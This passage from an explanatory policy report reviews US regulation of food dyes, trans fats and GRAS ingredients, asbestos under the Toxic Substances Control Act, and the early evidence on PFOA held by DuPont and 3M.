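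If dyes had no effect and each study made one comparison, chance would produce a significant result in about one of 25 studies. Many studies made several comparisons, and trials without significant results may have gone unpublished, but 13 is still a lot. The preservative doesn't fully explain the results either, because 13 of the 22 studies that used dyes alone found an association. But the studies were small, averaging 44 children. Among those that reported group averages, 7 of 14 found an association in parents' ratings, but only 1 of 7 found one in teachers' ratings.

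OEHHA also criticized the FDA's ADIs, which rest on animal studies 35 to 50 years old that did not test for effects on behavior. Its most striking comparison concerns tartrazine. In a 1994 Australian trial, 54 children took doses from 0 to 20 milligrams while their parents rated them. The researchers classified 24 as "reactors", whose behavior was significantly worse than the others' at 2 milligrams and above. OEHHA therefore treated 1 milligram as the dose with no observed effect:

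- 1 ÷ 25.5 kilograms, the typical weight of a seven-year-old, ≈ 0.04 milligrams per kilogram
- the FDA's ADI is 5 milligrams per kilogram, or about 128 milligrams for the same child

The gap is more than a hundredfold, but the trial is a weak basis for a new limit. The researchers identified the reactors by their responses to the dye, which guaranteed some difference between the groups. Two other studies looked for a relation between dose and behavior and found no clear one.

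Some of the animal evidence is also debatable. OEHHA cites a study in which rats made more memory errors on Allura Red at 7 milligrams per kilogram, the same as the human ADI. The paper's title attributes the changes to the high dose "rather than the ADI dose". OEHHA argues persuasively that the old studies can't rule out effects on behaviour, but its case for any particular replacement limit is weaker. The dye makers' association, IACM (2021), replied that the review did not establish that dyes cause harm.

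More recent reviews have not settled the matter. *Gut–Brain Inflammatory Pathways in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, from May 2025, cites an earlier review in which removing dyes reduced ADHD symptoms in two of six interventions. *Non-pharmacological Approaches to Managing Attention-Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder in Pediatric Populations*, from July 2025, reports that removing dyes had a small, statistically insignificant effect. Both reviews rely on older research on dyes and consider only whether a dye-free diet treats ADHD. Such a diet could fail as a general treatment even if dyes bother a minority of children.

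### The voluntary US phase-out

On April 22, 2025, the FDA and its parent department announced they would phase out petroleum-based dyes. They said they would work with industry to eliminate six of them (Red No. 40, Yellow Nos. 5 and 6, Blue Nos. 1 and 2, and Green No. 3) by the end of 2026. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called such dyes "poisonous compounds". All six remain legal, and CSPI's *FDA asked companies to cut food dyes. Is it enough?* notes that the plan relies on what Kennedy called an "understanding" with industry, apparently without a rule or a formal agreement.

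The target has since moved to the end of 2027, according to the FDA's *Tracking Food Industry Pledges to Remove Petroleum Based Food Dyes*. This list named 16 companies in August 2025. Nearly a year into the phase-out, The Food Institute's *The Latest in the War on Food Dyes* counted 23 pledges, four of them complete. By November 25, 2026, the FDA's list had 32 entries, 12 complete and 20 in progress. Some have deadlines after the new target, such as the American Bakers Association's, which is December 2028.

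Some of the completed pledges are substantial. Nestlé has finished removing the dyes from its US food and drinks, and Sam's Club has done the same for its own brand. Other completed pledges are narrow, such as the one from Mars, the maker of M&M's and Skittles, which counts as complete because the company offers some options without the dyes. PepsiCo's entry for new, colorless versions of Cheetos and Doritos is complete, but its pledge on Gatorade is still in progress. The count also leaves out companies that never made a pledge, so it doesn't measure how much dye children still eat.

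### A label, a ban or a pledge

A warning label suits a harm that affects only some children, because worried parents can avoid the dyes while everyone else ignores the warning. It also works before scientists have identified the responsible dye. Critics expect such warnings to frighten people unnecessarily. A. Wesley Burks, a member of the 2011 committee, argued that parents would read a warning about some children as a warning about "my child". US labels already list these dyes by name, which helps parents who suspect a problem but not those who have never heard of one. The FDA can require a warning only if it concerns a "material" fact about the food or the consequences of eating it, and public interest alone isn't enough.

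A ban would also protect children whose parents don't read labels, and it would apply to every company. Consumers would lose little, since the dyes add color but no nutrition. But the evidence isn't equally strong for all six dyes. OEHHA found no studies suitable for comparing the limits on blue and green dyes with the dyes' effects on behavior. The precautionary principle doesn't clearly support a ban either, because it concerns serious or irreversible damage, and nobody has shown that these effects last. The Delaney Clause required the FDA to ban Red No. 3 because it caused tumors in rats, but no similar law requires the agency to act on trials in children.

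Pledges can work faster than regulation, and the FDA doesn't have to prove harm to obtain them. Twelve entries were completed in 19 months, whereas the FDA spent decades on Red No. 3. Companies can also stagger the changes while they find substitutes. But they choose what to promise and can change their minds. CSPI points out that Mars promised in 2016 to remove dyes from all its products and then backed out. State bans and public concern may make companies more likely to keep their current pledges. BakeryAndSnacks' *FDA tracks progress as brands ditch artificial colors* (2026) reports bans in multiple states and a survey in which 67% of Americans were concerned about synthetic colors.

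None of these measures requires anyone to run the missing trials. The Southampton pilot suggested that researchers could test children in hours instead of weeks, which would make large trials of single dyes much cheaper. A better response in 2011 would have been to require the makers to pay for such trials, and to withdraw the dyes' approval if the results did not arrive by a fixed date.

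## Trans fats and the exemption for ingredients presumed safe

Companies need FDA approval to sell a new food dye, but they can sell many other new ingredients without the agency's approval or even its knowledge. The difference goes back to the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, which made a food additive illegal unless the FDA has issued a regulation permitting its use. To get one, a company must show a reasonable certainty of no harm. But Congress defined "food additive" to exclude anything that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. This exemption, which doesn't cover colors, spared the FDA from reviewing petitions for ingredients such as pepper and vinegar.

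Experts can base an ingredient's GRAS status on scientific evidence or, if people commonly ate the ingredient before January 1, 1958, on that experience. The second route resembles grandfathering but offers less protection, because new evidence can end an ingredient's GRAS status at any time, as the FDA explained in its order on trans fats in the Federal Register (2015). The experts need not be unanimous, but a "genuine dispute" among them disqualifies an ingredient.

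### How a company decides that its own ingredient is safe

This would be a demanding standard if someone independent applied it, but the company selling the ingredient may do so itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2010), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients*:

1. The company defines the ingredient and its intended use, because the exemption covers particular uses and not the substance as such.
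2. It gathers evidence that experts agree the use is safe. It can collect scientific reviews, cite a body such as the National Academies, or convene a panel, which may consist of its own staff or of experts it pays.
3. If it concludes that the use is GRAS, it can start selling. It doesn't have to tell the FDA.

Since 1997 the FDA has invited companies to notify it voluntarily. From 1998 through 2008 it received 274 notices. It had no questions about 211 of them, found that 16 did not justify the company's conclusion, and stopped evaluating 41 at the company's request. Six were still pending. A "no questions" letter helps a company sell to food manufacturers, some of which insist on one. But a company may sell the ingredient even after an unfavorable letter, and it is then up to the FDA to take enforcement action.

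The FDA once checked these ingredients more systematically. In 1969 it banned cyclamates, sweeteners that it had considered GRAS, and the president ordered a review of other GRAS ingredients. Between 1972 and 1982 a committee of outside scientists examined 422 ingredients and questioned the safety of 35, including salt. By the end of 2009 the FDA had affirmed 17 of the 35 as GRAS. It had not decided on the other 18 and could not readily tell GAO why.

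### Partially hydrogenated oils

Manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oils by reacting a liquid oil with hydrogen and stopping partway. The hydrogen removes some of the double bonds in the fat molecules, which makes the oil more solid. Some of the remaining double bonds change from the usual cis shape, with the neighboring hydrogen atoms on the same side of the bond, to the trans shape, with them on opposite sides. These oils were the main source of artificial trans fat. Bakers used them as shortening, and companies also put them in frostings, fillings and fried foods.

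The use of trans fats grew from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because, according to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, food companies were responding to public health advice to move away from animal fats and tropical oils.

The FDA never approved the two most common partially hydrogenated oils, made from soybean and cottonseed. The industry considered them generally recognized as safe (GRAS) because people had eaten them before 1958. In 1989 the FDA affirmed partially hydrogenated oil from menhaden, a fish, as GRAS because it was chemically and biologically comparable to the vegetable oils already in use. The agency therefore based a formal finding of safety on a presumption that nobody had properly tested.

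A year later, researchers published a trial in which 59 healthy men and women ate three diets for three weeks each. The diets were closely matched except for one component, which was trans fat, saturated fat or oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil. Compared with oleic acid, trans fat raised LDL ("bad") cholesterol and lowered HDL ("good") cholesterol. Saturated fat raised LDL more than trans fat did.

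Fifty-nine people were enough because the researchers measured blood cholesterol, which shifts a little in almost everyone. Detecting extra heart attacks, which happen to only a few people, would have taken a far larger trial. Researchers had run feeding trials on fats and blood cholesterol since the 1950s, so a company could have run one on these oils decades earlier, but the exemption meant that no company had to.

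Critics questioned an early trial because it used so much trans fat, the same objection that toxicologists face over high doses in rats. Later trials used less. By 2010 a combined analysis covered 23 trials and 28 levels of intake, the lowest only 0.4% of dietary energy. For each 1% of energy that people got from trans fat instead of cis-monounsaturated fat, the kind in olive oil, such analyses found that:

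- LDL rose by about 0.038 to 0.049 millimoles per liter
- HDL fell by about 0.008 to 0.013 millimoles per liter

The effect was proportional to the dose, with no sign of a level below which it disappeared. Toxicologists therefore had no harmless dose from which to calculate an acceptable daily intake (ADI).

Cholesterol predicts heart disease but isn't the disease itself, so researchers turned to cohort studies to examine the disease directly. A 2009 analysis combined the major cohorts, with almost 140,000 people and almost 5,000 cases of coronary heart disease. Each additional 2% of energy from trans fat, in place of carbohydrate, was associated with a 23% higher risk. On a 2,000-calorie diet, 2% is 40 calories, or about 4.4 grams of fat. The FDA estimated that Americans ate an average of 4.6 grams of trans fat a day in 2003.

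Cohort studies can't prove that trans fat causes heart disease, because people who eat a lot of it may differ in other ways. The feeding trials do show cause and effect, but only for cholesterol. Together, the two make a strong case that trans fat causes heart disease. The size of the effect is less certain, because the cohorts show a larger one than the changes in cholesterol would predict. The FDA suggests that trans fat also does harm in other ways, which is plausible, but other differences between the people in the cohorts could explain some of the gap.

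### Why doctors did not notice

If the 23% is entirely due to trans fat, then at the average intake of 2003 the oils accounted for about 19 of every 100 cases of coronary heart disease (0.23 ÷ 1.23). That is a large effect for a food ingredient, but no doctor could have seen it. Nearly everyone ate the oils, and their use had grown over decades, so doctors had no year or group of patients without trans fat for comparison. Nothing distinguished the 19 patients from the other 81, whose heart disease had causes such as smoking, age and high blood pressure.

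By 2012 average intake had fallen to 1.0 gram a day, or 0.5% of energy. The FDA's highest estimate was then that the oils caused 6 of every 100 cases. A hospital that expects 100 cases a year will see that number vary by about 10 through chance alone, so it would not have noticed the drop even if the oils had been removed overnight.

Orange No. 1, by contrast, gave children diarrhea soon after they ate the candy, and parents knew what their children had eaten. Complaints and case reports work well for such harms. GAO considered it "difficult, if not impossible" for health authorities to trace a problem to its source when an ingredient appears in hundreds of products and contributes to a common disease years later.

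### Labels, local bans and the 2015 order

Denmark was the first to act on the evidence, limiting artificial trans fat in 2003 to 2% of the fat in any food, as *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids* reports. That year the FDA issued a rule requiring companies to state the amount of trans fat on packages from January 2006. Many companies changed their recipes, and the FDA's estimate of average trans fat intake from the oils fell 72%, from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1.3 in 2010. The label worked partly by embarrassing manufacturers, so it also helped shoppers who never read it. The rule did not cover restaurant meals, but New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants from July 2007, and other local governments followed.

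CSPI, the consumer group behind the petition on Red No. 3, had asked the FDA in 2004 to revoke the oils' GRAS status. The scientist Fred Kummerow asked for a ban in 2009. The FDA must answer such petitions within 180 days, but it may answer that it hasn't decided, as it told CSPI in December 2004. It reached a tentative decision in November 2013 and a final one in June 2015, 11 years after CSPI's petition. Companies had until June 18, 2018, to stop using the oils unless the FDA approved a specific use. The three years gave them time to petition for approval, change recipes, and wait for farmers to grow other oilseeds.

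When the FDA did act, the law required it to show only that qualified experts no longer agreed the oils were safe, not that the oils were unsafe. Reports by the Institute of Medicine, WHO and others made that fairly easy. Some companies and trade groups argued that small amounts might be harmless, and an unpublished analysis suggested that the effect on LDL might not be proportional at low intakes. The FDA replied that an unpublished analysis could not show a consensus. Anyone who believed there was a safe level could submit the data and ask for approval, so the burden of proof was now on the companies.

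The FDA also checked for regrettable substitution, replacing a restricted substance with a similar one that proves harmful too. It modeled eight replacements, from soybean oil to butter. When it counted only the effect on LDL, a few of the most saturated fats came out worse than the oils they replaced. When it included HDL and other risk factors, every replacement reduced the risk.

The number of people the order would save was much less certain. The FDA estimated that replacing the remaining trans fat with other fats would prevent between 1,180 and 54,900 cases of coronary heart disease a year, depending on the replacement fat and on whether the agency used changes in LDL or the cohort results. The financial case was more robust. The FDA put the costs over 20 years at $6.2 billion and the benefits at $140 billion, and even its low estimate of the benefits, $11 billion, matched its high estimate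 of the costs.

### What the restaurant bans achieved in New York

Eleven counties in New York State restricted trans fat in restaurants between 2007 and 2011, so researchers could measure the effect by comparing them with counties that did not. Brandt, Myerson and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital admissions for myocardial infarction and stroke*, compared admissions in the two groups from 2002 to 2013. All the counties with restrictions were highly urban, so the researchers compared them with similarly urban ones. In 2006, 8.4 million adults lived in the counties that would restrict trans fat and 3.3 million lived in the comparison counties.

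Admissions were already falling across the state, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the bans with too much. Brandt and colleagues used a "difference-in-differences" design:

effect = (change in counties with restrictions) − (change in counties without them)

The second term removes whatever affected both groups, such as better drugs or the national label. According to the *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions*, the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, each county's own trend, and people who commuted between the two kinds of county.

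Cardiovascular Business's *Restrictions on trans-fatty acids associated with fewer hospitalizations* reports that three or more years after the restrictions began, hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke combined had fallen by an additional 6.2%. Admissions for heart attack alone had fallen by an additional 7.8%.

The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the bans. Their similar trends beforehand support this, but New York City may have adopted other health measures at about the same time, and the estimate would include their effects too. The size of the effect is also a little surprising. If each 2% of energy from trans fat raises the risk by 23%, a 7.8% fall in heart attacks implies that people cut their intake by roughly 0.7% of energy, or 1.5 grams a day. That is a lot for restaurant food alone, since the national average from all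 food was 1.3 grams a day by 2010. The bans probably did prevent heart attacks, though perhaps fewer than the estimate suggests.

### Ingredients the FDA has never seen

The FDA knew that partially hydrogenated oils were in food, but it has no list of the ingredients that companies have declared GRAS without telling it. When GAO tabulated the kinds of GRAS decision in 2010, it listed the number of these unreported ones as "Unknown". One international food company told GAO that it made about five such decisions a year, mostly on new uses of familiar ingredients. If 20 companies did the same, they would make 100 decisions a year without telling the FDA, four times the 25 or so it was hearing about.

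Critics of the system give much larger figures. They count more than 10,000 chemicals in processed food and estimate that thousands, including 99% of those introduced in the past 25 years, have never had a meaningful safety review. The 99% probably includes ingredients whose notices the FDA did read, so the share the agency has never seen is probably lower.

GAO's main criticism was that the FDA could not ensure the safety of ingredients it did not know about. Outside scientists and consumer groups can't challenge an undisclosed ingredient, and nobody can add up how much of it people eat across foods. GAO also worried about the expert panels, because few scientists are qualified to serve on them and the FDA had issued no guidance to companies on conflicts of interest. FDA officials were less concerned because they believed GRAS ingredients generally posed little risk.

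One part of the industry had already shown that disclosure was workable. The flavor manufacturers' association had told the FDA about all its GRAS decisions since 1960, more than 2,600 of them. The experts on its panel fill in a financial disclosure form and don't know which company submitted a flavoring.

GAO's web page on the report lists four of its six recommendations as implemented. For example, the FDA issued guidance on expert panels in 2022. The two most important recommendations are still open: to make companies inform the FDA of their GRAS decisions, and to re-examine existing ingredients systematically.

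### The 2026 proposal: notification without approval

The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), proposed on August 11, 2026, would make notification mandatory. Comments close on December 9. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said the rule would close "critical information gaps", according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026).

*No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes the FDA's proposal. A company would have to send the FDA the basis for its conclusion, unless an exception applied, such as an earlier "no questions" letter for the same use. The FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether to file the notice, and the company would meet its legal duty once the FDA filed it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026) notes that the FDA would check only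 whether the notice is complete at this stage. It would then generally respond within 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days each. A full review could take 405 days, and the company could sell the ingredient throughout.

For one year after the rule took effect, companies would be able to use a shorter form for ingredients already on sale, giving the ingredient's identity, its uses, and proof that it was already on the market. They would not have to include safety data at first, though the FDA could later demand a full notice or a petition for approval. The FDA would publish these entries, but a listing would not mean that it agreed the ingredient was safe. Shoppers could easily assume that the government had checked every ingredient on an official list called "generally recognized as safe."

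If the regulator does nothing, a product that requires approval stays off the market, while one that requires only notification stays on it. To remove the latter, the regulator has to object and enforce its objection. A notice gives the FDA the information it needs to act, but the agency still needs the time and the will to do so.

Notification would probably have made little difference to trans fats. The FDA knew about the oils and had a petition presenting the evidence, yet took 11 years to decide. Requiring approval might not have caught the problem either, since the FDA affirmed menhaden oil as safe in 1989. Approval would have helped only if the agency had required a cholesterol trial, which researchers already knew how to run.

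The best argument against requiring approval for everything is the FDA's limited capacity. From 2005 through 2008, it received about 25 voluntary notices a year and finished only 44% of its reviews within 180 days. If every new use of a familiar ingredient needed approval, harmless products would face long delays and reviewers would have less time for the risky ones. Notification lets the FDA pick the ingredients that deserve a closer look. But this only works if companies comply, and one of the sanctions is mild. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports that the FDA would consider a failure to notify when choosing which ingredients to review after they go on sale, which is hard to do for an ingredient it doesn't know about.

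The proposal may not survive in court. FDA officials told GAO in 2010 that they would need Congress to grant them the authority to require these notices, and in 2016 the FDA wrote that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so. In 1997 Congress made notification compulsory for food packaging materials but not for GRAS ingredients. The FDA now argues that the authority is implied because it has to enforce the approval requirement for additives, and it can't tell which supposedly GRAS ingredients are really unapproved additives unless companies disclose them. That is a sensible reason for the FDA to have the power, but a court may want clearer evidence that Congress granted it. A Senate bill described in Wiley Rein's *Reforming GRAS* (2025) would write compulsory notification into the law, but Congress has not passed it.

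## Asbestos and the US law on industrial chemicals

For almost 40 years, companies had to notify the US government about new industrial chemicals but did not need its approval. The FDA now proposes the same system for food ingredients. The law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act, covers those in products such as paints, plastics and brake linings, while other laws cover food, drugs and pesticides. Congress started debating the bill in 1971. Both industry and environmental groups objected, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, and it passed only in 1976, after a series of compromises.

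The Act let chemicals already in use stay on the market. There were 62,000 of them in 1979, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing new ones. By the time GAO examined the program in 1994, the official inventory had grown to about 72,000, so the original 62,000 made up 86% of it.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days ahead. It did not have to run safety tests first, and GAO reported in 2005 that companies generally didn't. The EPA's scientists often had to estimate a chemical's toxicity from that of similar molecules. If the agency took no action within the 90 days, the company could start production.

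### To order tests, the EPA first needed evidence

The EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment were exposed to it. There was usually little evidence that an untested chemical was risky, so the EPA needed test results to justify ordering the tests. It could avoid this problem by showing high production and exposure instead, but it still had to gather the data, much of which only the companies had. Companies did not have to look for evidence of substantial risk, though the Act required them to report any they came across.

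The EPA therefore ordered few tests. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that 14 years after the Act passed, the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing those. By 2006, according to GAO, it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. The EPA also asked companies to volunteer data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. Companies agreed to provide data on most of these, but the agreements left out more than 200.

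### Asbestos, a hazard that doctors already knew

The EPA had difficulty regulating asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat and fire, even though studies had already shown that it was dangerous. In 1924 the English pathologist William Cooke described a textile worker who had died after asbestos dust scarred her lungs. Six years later two British government investigators, Merewether and Price, reported such scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Some of their patients had only lived near the mines.

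Mesothelioma is very rare in people who have never encountered asbestos, so its cause was easier to spot than the link between trans fats and heart disease. But the cancer usually appears 20 to 50 years after the first exposure. Someone who started work with asbestos in 1976, the year of the Act, might fall ill between 1996 and 2026. Surveillance could therefore identify the cause only too late to help the people who had already breathed in the fibers.

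The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering restrictions on asbestos. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard a challenge to the final rule, described how the agency made it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). An EPA panel reviewed more than 100 studies. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1986 it proposed several kinds of ban and a labeling option. After more hearings and comments, it issued the final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), in July 1989. The rule banned asbestos from almost all products in three stages, ending in 1996.

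The agency estimated that the ban would save 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $4 million per life. When it gave less weight to lives saved further in the future, as economists do with future money, the estimate fell to 148 lives.

### Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA

Companies that made or used asbestos products sued, and in October 1991 the court threw out most of the ban. It did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer. It objected mainly that the EPA had not followed the Act's instruction to control unreasonable risks with the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection.

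The Act listed seven kinds of measure, from a total ban to milder ones such as warning labels. The court ruled that the EPA must start with the least burdensome and work upward, estimating the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had compared only a future with no further rules under the Act and a future with no asbestos production. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace controls would save, because it believed no level of exposure was free of risk, but the court said Congress had not asked it to eliminate all risk.

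This meant that justifying a ban took a lot of work. For a chemical with a dozen uses, the EPA would need 84 analyses to cover seven kinds of measure for each use, even before it considered combining measures.

The court also examined the costs product by product, using the EPA's own estimates:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost, $ million | Cost per life, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
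| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

By this measure, several of the bans look like poor value. But these five products account for most of the rule's cost and only about a fifth of the lives saved. Brakes and similar products account for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved. If the figures are comparable, subtracting the costs in the table from the total leaves $42 million to $90 million for all the other products, or less than $1 million per life saved. The court called the EPA's work on brakes its "most impressive" and said it would have been tempted to uphold that part if the numbers had been the only thing in dispute.

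The ban on asbestos brakes failed because of concerns about substitutes. A study that the EPA had commissioned from mechanical engineers warned that asbestos-free replacements might not work safely in older cars designed for asbestos brakes, and the EPA had not estimated how many people might die in crashes. For pipes, one likely substitute was PVC, whose production involves vinyl chloride, a human carcinogen. The EPA had estimated in other proceedings that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year. "A death is a death," the court wrote, whether asbestos or its replacement causes it. The court expected the EPA to respond when someone presented credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, but not to test every substitute. This reasonable demand guards against regrettable substitution.

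The court's treatment of time is harder to defend. The EPA had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and called any later ones "unquantified benefits". The judges rightly objected that this left the true benefits unknown, since a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the count ended. Yet they used figures from the same 13-year count to show that the bans cost too much. A longer count would have added more lives saved, but also some costs.

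They also told the EPA to discount each life from the date of the illness and not, as it had done, from the date of exposure. At the 3% annual rate in the EPA's estimates, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as:

1 ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ 0.41 of a death prevented today

The longer a cancer takes to appear, therefore, the more the discount weakens the case for preventing it. Discounting costs but not lives would cause other problems, as the judges pointed out, but their method gives much less weight to diseases that develop slowly.

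The ruling left in place the ban on products that were already off the US market when the EPA issued the rule. The EPA could have done the missing analysis for other products. Instead, it never again tried to ban the use of a chemical under the old law (Rothschild, 2024). Out of tens of thousands of existing chemicals, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* counts only five chemicals or classes of chemicals, including asbestos, that the EPA ever restricted under this part of the law.

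### The 2016 amendment

Congress rewrote much of the Act in 2016, in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The amendment made several changes:

- **New chemicals:** The EPA must make a finding on each one before production can begin. It can find that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, or it can impose restrictions or demand more data.
- **Existing chemicals:** The EPA must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way. It has three years for each, with a possible six-month extension, and normally two more years to issue a rule if it finds an unreasonable risk.
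- **Costs:** The EPA must ignore them when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It considers them only later, when choosing the restrictions, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome.
- **Tests:** The EPA can order tests when it needs data for a review, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous.

In May 2026, for example, the EPA finished evaluating 1,2-dichloroethane, which companies use mainly to make vinyl chloride. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that the EPA found an unreasonable risk from workplace exposure in 15 uses, without considering the cost of restrictions.

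Before the amendment, a company could start selling a new chemical if the EPA took too long to act, but now the chemical stays off the market until the EPA decides. Congress still did not require companies to submit a standard set of tests with each application, as the EU does for many chemicals, so reviewers have to justify a finding with whatever data the company provides or wait for more.

### The second asbestos ban

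Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated under the amended law. In March 2024, 45 years after its first notice on asbestos, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type American companies still imported. Some bans took effect within months, but plants that use asbestos to make chlorine got between five and 12 years to switch.

Industry groups argued that the rule went too far. A union wanted better protection for workers during the phase-out, and health groups wanted the ban to cover more types and uses of asbestos. In 2025 the court paused the case while the new administration reconsidered the rule, which it ended up defending. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026), one of the groups seeking a stronger rule, reports that a government lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that if the EPA couldn't ban asbestos, it was hard to see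 when it could ban any chemical.

The case came back to the Fifth Circuit, which left the ban in place without answering that question. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on November 19, the judges dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. The industry groups' opening brief had barely addressed the point. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first on asbestos under the Act to survive an appeal. The ban doesn't cover the asbestos already in older buildings.

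Another ruling suggests the EPA might have struggled if the judges had reached the substance of the case. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court struck down the EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, and the finding of unreasonable risk behind them. The 2016 amendment dropped the "least burdensome" requirement but kept the "substantial evidence" standard, which is stricter than the usual test for federal rules. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the judges sharply criticized the EPA's methods and held that the agency can't dismiss evidence in its files without a robust justification.

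### Late reviews of old and new chemicals

Even if the EPA met every deadline, it would finish only 20 evaluations every three years. At that rate, the 2,800 high-volume chemicals among the old ones would alone take some 400 years. Many of them probably don't need a full evaluation, but the EPA has to decide which ones do.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews*, published in 2023, found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines since June 2016, partly because it had not planned properly for the staff it needed. The EPA typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews of new chemicals within 90 days.

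The EPA has looked for ways to do less work on each existing chemical. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal to let the agency leave some uses of a chemical out of its review, along with exposures that it considers unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. This could free staff to review more dangerous uses. But several small exposures may add up to a large one, and the EPA could miss this if it sets them aside one at a time.

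### The dispute over delay

Chemical companies complain that the slow reviews harm both business and safety. Chris Jahn, head of the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, makes this argument in SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10*. According to the article, reviews of new chemicals have stalled and development is moving overseas, often to countries with weaker environmental rules. Delay may also keep customers on an older, more harmful product, because the old chemical stays legal while the EPA reviews its replacement. A strict standard that applies only to new chemicals can therefore leave people worse off.

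This argument is strong when the new chemical is safer, but many new chemicals don't replace anything harmful, and those that do may bring dangers of their own. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken the law, warning that children would suffer. More staff and better data from companies would speed up reviews without lowering the standard. The EPA could also review likely replacements for known hazards first.

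Both chambers of Congress considered changes to TSCA in 2026. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) compares a House draft from January with a Senate draft from February. The Senate committee said it wanted to improve the review of new chemicals. Industry had a chance to press for changes because the EPA's authority to charge companies fees was due to expire on September 30. The fees pay for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026).

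With the midterm elections approaching, Congress put off the amendments and extended the fees only until December 11 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but probably won't make larger changes to the law.

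## PFOA and the company data that regulators did not see

The best-known dispute over companies' duty to report substantial risks under the Toxic Substances Control Act concerned perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, also called C8). DuPont began using it in 1951 to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. 3M manufactured the PFOA and also made a close relative, PFOS, for Scotchgard, a stain repellent for fabrics.

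PFOA is one of the PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), often called "forever chemicals". Its molecule is a chain of eight carbon atoms, most of them bonded to fluorine. According to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*, the carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, and bacteria and sunlight hardly affect PFOA. It also dissolves in water, so it can travel from a factory to wells some distance away. The human body can't break it down either. PFOA attaches to proteins in the blood, and the kidneys return most of it to the blood instead of passing it into the urine. In 2005 the EPA estimated that people take about 4.4 years to get rid of half the PFOA in their bodies.

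### What 3M and DuPont learned

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, examined 39 internal documents that Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, obtained through litigation. The table combines their account with the EPA's. The finding on fish comes from a research review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

| Year | What the companies found |
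|---|---|
| 1961 | Low doses of chemicals used in making Teflon enlarge rats' livers (DuPont) |
| 1970 | PFOA is "highly toxic when inhaled" and moderately toxic when swallowed (DuPont) |
| 1970s | Fish contain PFOA and PFOS (3M) |
| 1978 | Workers near Teflon production often have raised liver enzymes (DuPont) |
| 1981 | PFOA changes the eyes of rat fetuses (3M), and it passes from pregnant workers to their babies (DuPont) |
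| 1987 | Tap water near the plant contains more PFOA than DuPont's own guideline allows; further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirm this |
| 1990 | Rats given PFOA develop benign testicular tumors (DuPont) |
| 1994 | Prostate cancer may be more common at a 3M plant that makes PFOA |

Much of this evidence was weak on its own. Harm to rats at high doses doesn't show that a few parts per billion in tap water are dangerous. The documents also come from one side's lawyer, so the collection may be missing documents that would help the companies.

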